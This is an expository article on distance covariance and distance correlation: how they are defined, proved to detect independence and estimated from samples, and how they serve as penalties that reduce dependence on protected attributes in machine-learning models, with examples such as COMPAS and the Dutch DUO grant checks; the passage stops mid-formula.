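# Distance covariance and distance correlation: testing and penalising statistical dependence in machine-learning models

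## Dependence, correlation and fairness: the background

Distance covariance and distance correlation measure how strongly two random quantities depend on each other. Gábor Székely, Maria Rizzo and Nail Bakirov introduced them in 2007. Across a whole population, both are zero only when the two quantities are independent, so dependence of any form makes them positive. Statisticians use them to test for dependence in data. Machine-learning researchers use them while training a model to make its predictions depend less on characteristics such as sex, ethnicity or age.

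The older and far better-known measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient. Newton (2009), in *Introducing the Discussion Paper by Székely and Rizzo*, recalled that zero correlation implies independence only if the data jointly follow a normal distribution. Measures without this limitation existed before 2007, but Newton thought them too complicated for the working statistician.

### Independence and correlation

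Two random variables X and Y are independent when knowing one tells nothing about the distribution of the other. Equivalently, for any set of values B that X might take and any set C that Y might take,

P(X in B and Y in C) = P(X in B) × P(Y in C).

Two dice thrown separately are independent, so the chance of a double six is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36. Height and weight are dependent, because weight is distributed differently among people two metres tall than in the whole population. Independence and dependence are defined in the same way for random vectors, which are lists of random variables, such as one person's height, weight and age.

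Covariance captures one kind of dependence. Writing E for the population average,

Cov(X, Y) = E[(X − E X)(Y − E Y)].

The product inside the brackets is positive when X and Y are both above or both below their averages, and negative when one is above and the other below. Covariance depends on the units, so measuring height in centimetres instead of metres multiplies it by 100. Pearson's correlation removes the units by dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of X and Y. The result lies between −1 and 1 and reaches those extremes only when all the points fall on a straight line.

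Independent variables have zero correlation (provided the correlation exists), but variables with zero correlation can still be dependent. For example, let X equal −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X². The average of X is 0 and the average of Y is 2/3. The product XY equals X³, which takes the same values as X and so also averages 0. The covariance, E(XY) − E(X)E(Y), is therefore 0 − 0 × 2/3 = 0, and the correlation is zero too. Yet X determines Y completely, and learning that X = 0 raises the probability that Y = 0 from 1/3 to 1.

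Correlation fails here because it measures how well a sloping straight line fits the data. The best-fitting line for the points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) is flat, because the fall from the first point to the second cancels the rise from the second to the third.

Variables can also be dependent but uncorrelated in distributions with many more than three points. Tjøstheim, Otneim and Støve (2018), in *Statistical dependence*, note that Y = X² has zero correlation with X whenever X and X³ both average zero. They simulated 500 observations of such a parabola with random noise added and found a Pearson correlation of −0.001. Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients, which use the ranks of the observations, were −0.03 and −0.02, because they also measure a general upward or downward trend. This matters in practice in finance, where the standard models of market volatility have returns that are uncorrelated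 over time but strongly dependent through the changing level of volatility.

### Tests and penalties

A sample never matches the population exactly, so even independent variables usually have a sample correlation slightly off zero. A hypothesis test is a way to judge whether the departure from zero is larger than chance would readily produce. The analyst starts from a null hypothesis, here that X and Y are independent, and computes a test statistic, which measures how far the data lie from what the null hypothesis predicts. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. By convention, researchers usually reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05 (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023, *On p-Values and Statistical Significance*).

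People often misread p-values, and *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 misinterpretations of tests and related methods. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1 per cent chance of being true. A large p-value also does not establish independence, because the same data may be compatible with many forms of dependence, especially if the sample is small. With a very large sample, a dependence too weak to matter can produce a tiny p-value. Anyone who tests a model for unfair dependence therefore needs an estimate of the dependence's size as well as the p-value.

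The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false. Power usually rises with the sample size and the strength of the dependence, but only if the statistic responds to the kind of dependence present. In the three-point example, a standard test of Pearson's correlation at the 5 per cent level rejects independence in only about 0.6 per cent of large samples, compared with 5 per cent if X and Y were independent. The sample correlation has half the variance around zero that it would have under independence, so it crosses the test's threshold less often, and collecting more data does not change this.

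A dependence measure can also enter the training of a model. Training means choosing the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so as to make a prediction loss small; a typical loss is the average squared difference between predictions and true outcomes. A penalised objective adds a second term:

prediction loss + λ × (a measure of something unwanted).

The penalty weight λ sets how much dependence counts relative to prediction loss. Suppose model M has a prediction loss of 0.20 and an unwanted dependence of 0.10, while model N has a loss of 0.22 and a dependence of 0.02. With λ = 0, M has the lower total, but N has the lower total at any λ above 0.25. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) uses this form of objective to penalise dependence between predictions and protected attributes. It leaves λ to the decision-maker, who has to choose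 how much accuracy to give up.

Training commonly uses gradient descent, which calculates how the objective would change if each parameter moved slightly, then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. The penalty must therefore have a usable derivative with respect to the predictions, which a simple yes-or-no answer about dependence lacks.

### Fairness as a statement about independence

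A protected attribute is a characteristic that the law forbids using as a basis for discrimination. In the United States, protected attributes include race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability, though the list varies by statute (*Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter from Stanford's MSE 125 course). Below, A denotes the protected attribute, Y the true outcome and Ŷ the model's prediction of Y.

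Demographic parity holds when Ŷ is independent of A. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means every group has the same rate of positive predictions. For a numerical prediction, such as an insurance premium, the whole distribution must be the same in every group, not just the average. If every man pays 500 euros while half of women pay 300 and half pay 700, the averages are equal, but anyone charged 300 must be a woman. Lee and colleagues adopt this strong version of demographic parity.

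Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined equalised odds as independence of the prediction Ŷ and the attribute A given the true outcome Y. Among people with the same true outcome, the prediction must have the same distribution whatever their attribute. For yes-or-no predictions, this means that the true positive rate (the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags) and the false positive rate (the share of people without the outcome whom it flags) must each be equal across groups.

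Stanford MSE 125 computed these rates for COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. It used data on 5,278 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years, on record | 52.3% | 39.1% |
| Flagged | 57.6% | 33.1% |
| Flagged, among those who reoffended | 71.5% | 50.4% |
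| Flagged, among those who did not | 42.3% | 22.0% |

The flags violate demographic parity because the proportions flagged in the two groups differ, at 57.6 and 33.1 per cent. They also violate equalised odds in both of the last two rows. A perfect predictor would flag exactly the people who went on to reoffend, 52.3 per cent of one group and 39.1 per cent of the other, and so would satisfy equalised odds but violate demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues regard it as a serious flaw that demographic parity can rule out a perfect predictor. They add that parity permits a lender to accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another if the acceptance rates match.

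Equalised odds also has a weakness, because it treats the recorded outcome as the truth. The COMPAS data record re-arrests, which depend on where and whom the police patrol as well as on who offends. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) point out in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, that satisfying the criterion does no good when the target variable reflects past injustice. They also note that when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, even the best available predictor will generally have unequal error rates, so equalising them makes predictions worse for some group than they could be. Statistics can measure how far a model is from either criterion, for single attributes or for combinations such as sex and ethnicity together, but it cannot settle which criterion suits a given decision.

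### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Leaving A out of the model's inputs, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, guarantees neither criterion, because other inputs can carry information about A and so act as proxies for it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose data do not include skin colour, but whose system predicts default from postcodes. Where neighbourhoods differ in their ethnic make-up, postcode can act as a proxy for skin colour.

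The Dutch education agency DUO had this problem with its checks on student grants. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and DUO used a risk score to decide whose homes to visit. The score had three criteria, and students scored higher if they took a vocational course, were younger or lived closer to their parents, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024). Migration background was not a criterion, but students with a migration background usually live closer to their parents (NL Times, 2024, *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background*), and inspectors visited them more often. The education minister acknowledged the discrimination and apologised.

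Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, reports that Weerts and colleagues distinguished simple proxies, where a single feature is linked to the protected attribute, from complex proxies, where a set of features is jointly linked to it. Complex proxies are hard to spot by inspecting features one at a time. Suppose that many features each follow a normal distribution in two equally large groups, that the group averages lie only 0.2 standard deviations apart, and that the features are independent within each group. With one such feature, a classifier can guess a person's group correctly 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With a hundred features the figure rises to 84 per cent, and with four hundred to 98 per cent. *Classification* gives browsing histories as a real example, where each website visited reveals little about a person's gender but the whole list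 reveals a good deal. If a developer deletes the protected attribute from the inputs of a model that used it, retraining will tend to recover the same information from the remaining features.

Deleting the protected attribute can still help. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, trained models with and without it on US census data and on records of Swiss job-seekers. Leaving it out cut the gap between groups in positive predictions by roughly 15 to 80 per cent, and accuracy never fell by as much as 1 per cent. In one of the Swiss experiments, a model that used gender placed 8.3 per cent of women and 3.9 per cent of men in a category too high-risk to receive job training. Without gender, the figures were 6.1 and 4.5 per cent. In a simulation by Stanford MSE 125, the gap in average predictions widened from 0.105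 to 0.147 after deletion, but this is poor evidence about deletion alone because the model without the protected attribute also lacked the only legitimate predictor of the outcome.

Removing the proxies as well discards useful information, since many of them are relevant to the decision. The length of a person's credit history, for example, helps to predict repayment but also reveals something about age. A penalty avoids the choice between keeping and removing such proxies because it acts on the predictions without changing the inputs. It requires the protected attribute in the training data, but the finished model does not need it as an input. Lee and colleagues point out that this matters in the European Union, where the law forbids insurers to set prices by gender.

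The penalty discourages only the dependence that its measure detects. Some earlier methods penalised Pearson's correlation, which can miss dependence entirely, as the three-point example shows. Let X stand for young, middle-aged and old drivers, and let Y be a predicted accident risk that is high for the young and the old and low for the middle-aged. The correlation between age and prediction is zero, so the penalty is zero, even though one can tell from the prediction exactly who is middle-aged. Correlation can also understate a dependence confined to a small part of a group. Suppose two groups are equally large, and a feature equals 1 for 2 per cent of one group and 0 for everyone else. The feature's correlation with membership of that group is only about 0.10, yet a value of 1 identifies a member with certainty.

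A dependence measure that serves as both a test and a penalty must be zero only when the variables are independent. It must also be computable from a sample and differentiable with respect to the predictions, so that gradient descent can reduce it.

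## How distance covariance and distance correlation are defined

Distance covariance compares distances between pairs of observations. If people who differ widely in age also tend to differ widely in predicted risk, then age and predicted risk are dependent. Raw distances miss some kinds of dependence, however, so Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov (2007), in *Measuring and Testing Dependence by Correlation of Distances*, adjusted the distances before comparing them. The resulting quantity, dCov², has several equivalent formulas. One of them needs only arithmetic, and another makes it easy to prove that zero means independence. (The 2007 paper gave the name "distance covariance" to the square root of dCov², while some later authors use it for dCov² itself.)

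### Centred distances

Let (X, Y) and (X′, Y′) be two independent draws from the same population, such as two people picked at random. Write |X − X′| for the distance between their X values. This is the absolute difference if X is a single number and the straight-line (Euclidean) distance if X is a vector. Next, centre the distance:

Δ(X, X′) = |X − X′| − m(X) − m(X′) + m,

where m(X) is the average distance from the point X to the rest of the population, m(X′) is the same for X′, and m is the average distance between two random draws. Centring removes the effect of one draw simply being an outlying point. With Y treated in the same way,

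dCov²(X, Y) = E[Δ(X, X′) Δ(Y, Y′)].

Newton thought the procedure simple enough to explain to a colleague during a lift ride.

In the earlier example, X equals −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y = X². The average distance from −1 to a random draw of X is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1. The average distances from 0 and 1 are 2/3 and 1, so the overall average is m = 8/9. The corresponding Y values are 1, 0 and 1, with average distances of 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3 and an overall average of 4/9. Two independent draws can produce nine equally likely pairs.

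| X and X′ | Pairs | Distance in X | Centred | Distance in Y | Centred | Product of centred distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both −1, or both 1 | 2 | 0 | −10/9 | 0 | −2/9 | 20/81 |
| Both 0 | 1 | 0 | −4/9 | 0 | −8/9 | 32/81 |
| One is 0, the other is not | 4 | 1 | 2/9 | 1 | 4/9 | 8/81 |
| One is −1, the other 1 | 2 | 2 | 8/9 | 0 | −2/9 | −16/81 |

The nine products add up to (40 + 32 + 32 − 32)/81 = 72/81, so their average, dCov², is 8/81. This is positive even though Pearson's covariance is zero.

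The same centred distances can also form a centred distance matrix, which has one row and one column per point. For X, its rows are (−10/9, 2/9, 8/9), (2/9, −4/9, 2/9) and (8/9, 2/9, −10/9). For Y, they are (−2/9, 4/9, −2/9), (4/9, −8/9, 4/9) and (−2/9, 4/9, −2/9). Every row and column sums to zero.

Without centring, the covariance between pairwise distances can be zero even when X and Y are dependent. In *Distance Covariance, Independence, and Pairwise Differences*, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2024) give the example of a population of four equally likely points: (−1, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0.6) and (0, −1). X and Y are dependent, because Y is always 1 when X is −1 or 1 and never 1 when X is 0. The ordinary covariance between |X − X′| and |Y − Y′| is nevertheless zero, while the centred distances give dCov² = 0.1.

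The difference comes from pairs that have identical raw distances. Drawing the same point twice always gives a distance of zero in both variables, but the centred distances still depend on where the point lies. Two draws of (−1, 1) give centred distances of −1.25 for X and −0.4 for Y, while two draws of (0, −1) give −0.25 and −2.

### Products of plain distances

Multiplying out the centred form gives a formula in plain distances. With Y held fixed, Δ(Y, Y′) averages zero over Y′, and the same is true with the roles reversed. The corrections m(X), m(X′) and m each involve at most one of the two draws, so their products with Δ(Y, Y′) also average zero. That leaves E[|X − X′| Δ(Y, Y′)]. Expanding Δ(Y, Y′), with (X″, Y″) as a third independent draw, gives

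dCov²(X, Y) = E[|X − X′| |Y − Y′|] + E|X − X′| E|Y − Y′| − 2 E[|X − X′| |Y − Y″|].

The first term multiplies the X distance and the Y distance between the same two people. The second term takes the two distances from unrelated pairs, and the last takes them from pairs that have one person in common. For the three-point example, the three averages are 4/9, 32/81 and 10/27, and 4/9 + 32/81 − 2 × 10/27 is again 8/81.

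Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Energy statistics*, rearranged this formula to show how dCov² differs from the covariance of distances:

dCov²(X, Y) = Cov(|X − X′|, |Y − Y′|) − 2 Cov(|X − X′|, |Y − Y″|).

In the four-point population the first covariance is zero and the second is −0.05, so the second supplies the whole of dCov².

### Why zero means independence

The formulas in distances do not make it obvious that dCov² is never negative, or that it is zero only under independence. For this, Székely and colleagues defined dCov² through characteristic functions. The characteristic function of X is

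f_X(t) = E[exp(i t·X)],

where i is the square root of −1 and t·X multiplies the matching components of t and X and adds the results. Since exp(i t·X) equals cos(t·X) + i sin(t·X), the function records the average of a wave at every frequency t. Taken over all t, these averages determine the distribution of X completely.

The joint characteristic function is f_{X,Y}(t, s) = E[exp(i t·X + i s·Y)]. X and Y are independent exactly when it equals f_X(t) f_Y(s) for every t and s. The gap between the two is the covariance between a wave in X and a wave in Y:

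f_{X,Y}(t, s) − f_X(t) f_Y(s) = E[(exp(i t·X) − f_X(t)) (exp(i s·Y) − f_Y(s))].

dCov² adds up the squared size of this gap over all frequencies. If X has p components and Y has q,

dCov²(X, Y) = 1/(c_p c_q) ∫∫ |f_{X,Y}(t, s) − f_X(t) f_Y(s)|² / (|t|^(1+p) |s|^(1+q)) dt ds,

with c_d = π^((1+d)/2) / Γ((1+d)/2). Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The first two constants are c_1 = π and c_2 = 2π, so for two single numbers the weight is 1/(π² t² s²).

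*A Basic Treatment of the Distance Covariance* (Edelmann, Terzer and Richards, 2022) gives a short proof of the zero property. If X and Y are independent, the gap is zero at every t and s, so the integral is zero. If they are dependent, the gap is nonzero for at least one pair of frequencies. Because characteristic functions are continuous, the gap is also nonzero throughout some region around that pair. The weight is positive everywhere, so this region contributes a positive amount to the integral. The integrand is never negative, so no other region can cancel that amount, and dCov² is positive.

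In the three-point example, the characteristic functions are

- f_X(t) = (1 + 2 cos t)/3,
- f_Y(s) = (1 + 2 exp(i s))/3,
- f_{X,Y}(t, s) = (1 + 2 cos t exp(i s))/3.

Subtracting the product of the two marginal characteristic functions from the joint one gives (2/9)(1 − cos t)(1 − exp(i s)), which is zero only where t or s is a multiple of 2π. Integrating its squared modulus against the weight function gives 8/81 again.

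The link between the integral and the distances is the identity

∫ (1 − cos(t·x)) / |t|^(1+d) dt = c_d |x|,

where the integral runs over all vectors t with d components. With d = 1, substituting t/|x| for t brings a factor |x| outside the integral, and the remaining integral of (1 − cos t)/t² equals π. In higher dimensions, rotating x does not change the integral, so the result depends only on the length of x.

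To use the identity, write the squared gap as the gap times its complex conjugate, and use independent draws to combine the products of averages. The result has the same pattern as the formula in plain distances, with cos(t·(X − X′)) in place of |X − X′| and the corresponding cosines for Y. (The sine terms cancel because the weight is the same at t and −t.) Then apply

cos u cos v = (1 − cos u)(1 − cos v) + cos u + cos v − 1.

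Each of the last three pieces has the same average in all three terms. The coefficients of those terms, 1, 1 and −2, sum to zero, so these pieces cancel. Only the products (1 − cos u)(1 − cos v) remain, and the identity turns each of them into a product of distances.

### Why the averages must be finite

The weight grows without limit as t or s approaches zero, so the gap has to shrink fast enough there for the integral to be finite. It does so whenever E|X| and E|Y| are finite, a condition known as having finite first moments. To prove this, Székely and colleagues applied the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds a covariance by the spreads of the two variables:

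|f_{X,Y}(t, s) − f_X(t) f_Y(s)|² ≤ (1 − |f_X(t)|²)(1 − |f_Y(s)|²).

The right-hand side is the product of a function of t and a function of s. Integrating each factor gives the bound dCov² ≤ E|X − X′| E|Y − Y′|, which is finite if X and Y have finite first moments.

The bound fails for the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Its characteristic function is exp(−|t|), so 1 − |f_X(t)|² is close to 2|t| near zero. Dividing by t² leaves about 2/|t|, whose integral near zero is infinite. For such variables, Székely and colleagues suggested raising distances to a power below 1 or transforming the variables into bounded ones without losing information. Predicted probabilities and ages are bounded, so they meet the condition.

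The formula in plain distances needs a slightly stronger condition. Böttcher, Keller-Ressel and Schilling (2018), in *Detecting independence of random vectors*, showed that all its terms are finite if E(|X| |Y|) is also finite. Suppose that Y = X and that X has a finite mean but infinite variance. The first and last terms are then both infinite, so their difference is undefined, but the integral and the average product of centred distances are still finite.

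### The choice of weight

Any positive weight for which the integral exists makes dCov² zero only under independence, because the proof uses only those two properties of the weight. Székely and colleagues also wanted a correlation that does not depend on the units of measurement, a requirement that rules out many otherwise natural weights.

An integrable weight, such as a bell curve, has a finite total over all frequencies. With such a weight, the measured dependence can change with the units of X and Y. Recording lengths in kilometres instead of metres, for example, multiplies X and Y by a small number ε. The waves then become almost straight lines over the range of the data, and the gap is close to −ε² t s Cov(X, Y). As ε approaches zero, the squared correlation built from this weight approaches ρ², the square of Pearson's correlation. In the three-point example ρ is zero, so a large enough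 unit could make the measured dependence arbitrarily small.

The weight 1/(|t|^(1+p) |s|^(1+q)) is not integrable and avoids this problem. Multiplying X by a and Y by b multiplies dCov² by |ab|, and dividing by suitable measures of spread cancels this factor. Rotating X or Y doesn't change dCov², because the weight depends only on the lengths of t and s. Shifting X multiplies its wave by a number of size 1, so the size of the gap stays the same.

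Székely and Rizzo proved in 2012 that, under some technical conditions, only this weight, up to a constant factor, makes distance covariance unaffected by shifts and rotations and proportional to the units. The inventors had not presented it as the only reasonable choice in 2007. Székely and Rizzo summarised the 2012 result in *Energy statistics*, and they sketched the reasoning for energy distance, a related measure of how far apart two distributions are. In one dimension, suppose the weight is w(t) and multiplying the data by a must multiply the result by |a|. A change of variable in the integral then gives w(s/a) = a² w(s). Setting s = 1 gives w(1/a) = a² w(1), so w(t) must be a constant divided by t².

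The result depends on requiring dCov² to change in proportion to each variable's unit. If only the correlation has to be unit-free, one can raise every distance to a power α, for any α between 0 and 2, and adjust the weight to match. At α = 2, a value of zero no longer implies independence, because for single variables the distance correlation equals the absolute value of Pearson's correlation. Lyons (2013) extended the theory to more general distances in *Distance Covariance in Metric Spaces*.

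### Covariance after random transformations

*Brownian Distance Covariance* (Székely and Rizzo, 2009) gives another interpretation of dCov². When two variables are dependent but their Pearson covariance is zero, some transformation of them will still have a nonzero covariance. In the three-point example, X² and Y have a positive covariance. One could therefore detect dependence by transforming both variables at random, squaring their covariance so that positive and negative values do not cancel, and averaging over many random transformations.

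Székely and Rizzo took the transformations from Brownian motion, the standard mathematical model of a continuous, jittery random path. Let W be such a path, with W(0) = 0 and an average of zero at every point. Its values at two points u and v have covariance |u| + |v| − |u − v|, twice the usual convention. Let W′ be a second, independent path. They proved that, for variables with finite second moments (finite averages of |X|² and |Y|²),

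dCov²(X, Y) = the average, over all paths W and W′, of Cov(W(X), W′(Y))².

Distances enter the result through the term |u − v| in the covariance of the path. Replacing both random paths with the identity function in the same construction gives the square of Pearson's covariance.

The three-point example makes the difference visible. Since W(0) and W′(0) are zero, a little algebra gives

Cov(W(X), W′(Y)) = (W(−1) + W(1)) W′(1) / 9.

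When W is the identity function, W(−1) + W(1) = −1 + 1 = 0, so the covariance is zero. When W is a Brownian path, its values at −1 and 1 are independent, each with variance 2, so the square of their sum averages 4. The square of W′(1) averages 2, so the average squared covariance is 4 × 2/81 = 8/81.

### Distance variance and distance correlation

The distance variance of X is its distance covariance with itself:

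dVar²(X) = dCov²(X, X) = E[Δ(X, X′)²].

The distance variance of X is zero only if X is constant. Shifts and rotations leave it unchanged, and multiplying X by b multiplies it by b². Its square root satisfies a set of axioms for measures of spread, according to *An Updated Literature Review of Distance Correlation and its Applications* (2017).

Distance correlation divides dCov² by the spreads of the two variables and takes the square root:

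dCor(X, Y) = √( dCov²(X, Y) / √(dVar²(X) dVar²(Y)) ).

If X or Y is constant, dCor is zero by definition. In the three-point example, averaging the squares of the centred distances gives dVar²(X) = 40/81 and dVar²(Y) = 16/81, so dCor² = 8/√(40 × 16) = 1/√10, and dCor = 10^(−1/4), or about 0.56.

Some authors, including Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, omit the final square root. They report a distance correlation of about 0.24 for Y = X² when X is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Taking the square root gives about 0.49 on the usual scale.

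Distance correlation lies between 0 and 1, and for variables with finite first moments it is 0 exactly when they are independent. Replacing Y by −Y leaves every distance the same, so a positive value does not show whether Y tends to rise or fall with X. Distance correlation is also symmetric, so dCor(X, Y) = dCor(Y, X) even when X determines Y but Y does not determine X, as in the three-point example.

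Székely and colleagues proved that the dCor of a sample equals 1 only if the Y values are a copy of the X values after some combination of shifting, rotating, reflecting and rescaling. For single variables, this means that all the points lie on a straight line. X can therefore determine Y completely even when dCor is 0.56, so this value is not the share of Y that X explains.

Székely and Rizzo proved that if X and Y are dependent, adding noise to Y that is independent of both X and Y always lowers dCov².

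Shifts, rotations and changes of scale do not affect dCor, provided that rescaling multiplies all components of a vector by the same number. Changing the units of just one component can alter the result. For example, if a vector holds a person's age in years and income in euros, income almost entirely determines the distances between people, because incomes differ by thousands and ages by tens. Recording income in thousands of euros gives age far more influence. Székely and colleagues proposed a variant that removes this dependence on the units of individual components by first standardising the vector using its covariance matrix.

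For two yes-or-no variables, distance correlation equals the absolute value of Pearson's correlation. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw showed that dCov² is then the sum, over the four possible combinations of values, of the squared difference between the joint probability and the product of the separate probabilities. Each difference has the same absolute value as the ordinary covariance, so dCov² = 4 Cov(X, Y)². Pearson's correlation therefore detects any dependence between a yes-or-no prediction and membership of one of two groups. The two measures can differ when either variable takes more than two values, such as a risk score or age.

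### The normal case

If X and Y jointly follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, then dCor depends on ρ alone. Székely and colleagues derived the formula

dCor² = [ρ arcsin ρ + √(1 − ρ²) − ρ arcsin(ρ/2) − √(4 − ρ²) + 1] / (1 + π/3 − √3).

At ρ = 0.5 the numerator is about 0.065 and the denominator about 0.315, so dCor is about 0.45. At ρ = 0.9 it is about 0.87. In the normal case dCor never exceeds |ρ| and, for nonzero ρ, is more than 0.89 times |ρ|. It therefore stays close to |ρ| in the setting where Pearson's correlation works best.

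This ordering does not hold for other distributions. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw examined the standard bivariate t-distribution, whose density looks much like that of two independent normal variables. With more than two degrees of freedom (which control how heavy the tails are), its Pearson correlation is zero, and the average of Y is the same for every value of X. But Y varies more as X moves away from zero, so the variables are dependent. In simulations with 100,000 draws, the distance correlation fell towards zero as the degrees of freedom rose from 2 to 20 and the distribution approached a normal distribution with independent X and Y.

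## Computing them from a sample

The simplest way to estimate dCov² from n observations is to treat the sample as the whole population. Székely and colleagues set out the calculation in four steps.

1. Compute the distance a_ij = |X_i − X_j| for every pair of observations, and b_ij = |Y_i − Y_j| in the same way. Each set of distances forms a table with n rows, n columns and zeros on the diagonal.
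2. Double-centre each table: from every entry, subtract its row mean and its column mean, then add the grand mean. Call the results A and B.
3. Multiply A and B entry by entry.
4. Average the n² products.

The result is V = (1/n²) Σ A_ij B_ij. The sample distance variances and distance correlation follow from it as in the population.

Suppose two yes-or-no variables, X and Y, coded 0 and 1, take the values (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) for four people. Every row mean in both distance matrices is 1/2, so a centred entry is 1/2 where two people differ and −1/2 where they agree. The four diagonal products, which compare each person with themselves, are all 1/4 and add up to 1. Of the other twelve products, four are 1/4 and eight are −1/4, so they add up to −1. V is therefore 0, as expected when X gives no information about Y in the sample.

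### Why the estimate is never negative but usually too high

V is the dCov² of a population containing only the n observations, each with probability 1/n. It therefore equals an integral of a squared difference between characteristic functions, which cannot be negative. Edelmann (2026) notes in *Approximating the Null Distribution of Generalized Distance Covariance* that −A and −B are both positive semi-definite, meaning that the sum of z_i z_j (−A_ij) is at least zero for any numbers z_1, …, z_n, and likewise for −B. This also implies that V cannot be negative, because the entrywise products of two such matrices never have a negative sum.

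As the sample grows, V converges to dCov² if X and Y have finite first moments. In a finite sample of independent variables, however, chance nearly always leaves some dependence. V counts all of it as positive, so its average is above zero. Write m_X for E|X − X′| and m_Y for E|Y − Y′|. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *The distance correlation t-test of independence in high dimension*, showed that under independence

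average of V = (n − 1)/n² × m_X m_Y.

Cope (2009), in a discussion of *Brownian Distance Covariance*, pointed out that most of this bias comes from the diagonal. The distance from an observation to itself is zero, and centring does not remove the difference between these zeros and the other entries. Off the diagonal, an entry of A averages m_X/n, but on the diagonal it averages m_X/n − m_X. The same holds for B, so the diagonal products are large and positive on average even if X and Y are unrelated. They account for (n − 1)/n of the bias, or 97 per cent with 30 observations.

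The bias can also be downward if X and Y are dependent. For example, if X is a fair coin flip coded as 0 or 1 and Y = X, then dCov² is 1/4. V equals 1/4 only when the sample has as many heads as tails, and is lower otherwise.

### Long vectors and small samples

The bias is most misleading when X and Y are long vectors. If a vector has many independent components of similar size, the typical distance between two people grows with the square root of the number of components, while the spread of those distances hardly changes, so any two people are almost equally far apart. The distance table for X then has zeros on its diagonal and values close to m_X everywhere else, and the table for Y has the same pattern with m_Y. After centring, one table is nearly a multiple of the other, so the sample distance correlation is close to 1 even though X and Y are independent.

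Székely and Rizzo proved that, for a class of distributions that includes independent standard normal vectors, the sample distance correlation tends to 1 as both dimensions grow while n stays fixed. They illustrated this with 30 observations of two independent vectors with uniformly distributed components. The sample distance correlation was 0.43 when each vector had one component and 0.998 when each had 1,024.

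Unequal dimensions create the opposite problem, a value that is too low. According to *An Updated Literature Review of Distance Correlation and its Applications*, the population distance correlation between a low-dimensional vector X and a high-dimensional vector Y is close to 0. This can happen even if X is one of the components of Y, because a single component barely affects the distances between high-dimensional vectors. A protected attribute can therefore have a low distance correlation with a large set of internal features even when it depends on them completely. Bias correction does not help, because the population value itself is low.

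### The bias-corrected estimator

Székely and Rizzo proposed a first correction in their *Rejoinder* (2009) to Cope and other discussants, but it removes the bias exactly only under independence. The version now in general use comes from Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities*. It replaces double centring with U-centring, which sets the diagonal to zero and changes the divisors. For i ≠ j,

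Ã_ij = a_ij − a_i·/(n − 2) − a_·j/(n − 2) + a_··/((n − 1)(n − 2)),

where a_i· is the sum of row i, a_·j the sum of column j and a_·· the sum of the whole table. With B̃ computed in the same way, the bias-corrected estimator is

U = 1/(n(n − 3)) × Σ_{i≠j} Ã_ij B̃_ij.

The average of U over repeated samples is exactly dCov², whether or not X and Y are independent. The new divisors make every entry of Ã and B̃ average zero. If X and Y are independent, the average of a product of these entries is the product of their averages, so it is also zero.

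U requires at least four observations because one term of the population formula, written in plain distances, involves two unrelated pairs of observations. With only three, every U-centred entry and the divisor n(n − 3) are zero. Huo and Székely (2014), in *Fast Computing for Distance Covariance*, proved that U equals the average of the values it takes on every possible group of four observations in the sample.

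In the four-person example, a U-centred entry is 1/3 where two people differ and −2/3 where they agree. Four of the twelve off-diagonal products are 1/9 and eight are −2/9, so they sum to −4/3. Dividing by n(n − 3) = 4 gives U = −1/3, compared with V = 0.

An unbiased estimator must sometimes be negative. If two separate fair coins generate many samples of four paired tosses, some samples will look dependent by chance and give positive values, so others, such as the perfectly balanced one, must give negative values for U to average zero. A negative U means that the sample shows less dependence than independent variables typically would, not that Y falls as X rises. In practice, one can read it as an estimate of zero, but replacing all negative values with zero before averaging would bring back an upward bias.

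The corrected distance correlation divides U by the square root of the product of the two corrected distance variances. It lies between −1 and 1 and estimates dCor², not dCor. In the example it is −1/2. In the simulation with 30 observations, it stayed between −0.12 and 0.12 at every dimension from 1 to 16,384.

Software does not always report distance correlation on the same scale. In the *dcorT* manual page for their R package energy, Rizzo and Szekely describe the corrected output as a squared distance correlation, so a corrected value of 0.04 corresponds to a dCor of 0.2.

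### Time and memory

The four-step calculation needs about n² distances, so doubling the sample quadruples the work. Storage can run out first. For 20,000 observations, the two distance tables take 6.4 gigabytes, as Tsagris and Papadakis (2025), in *Fast and light-weight energy statistics using the R package estats*, calculated. Their package avoids storing the tables by using the formula

U = D/(n(n − 3)) − 2S/(n(n − 2)(n − 3)) + a_·· b_··/(n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)),

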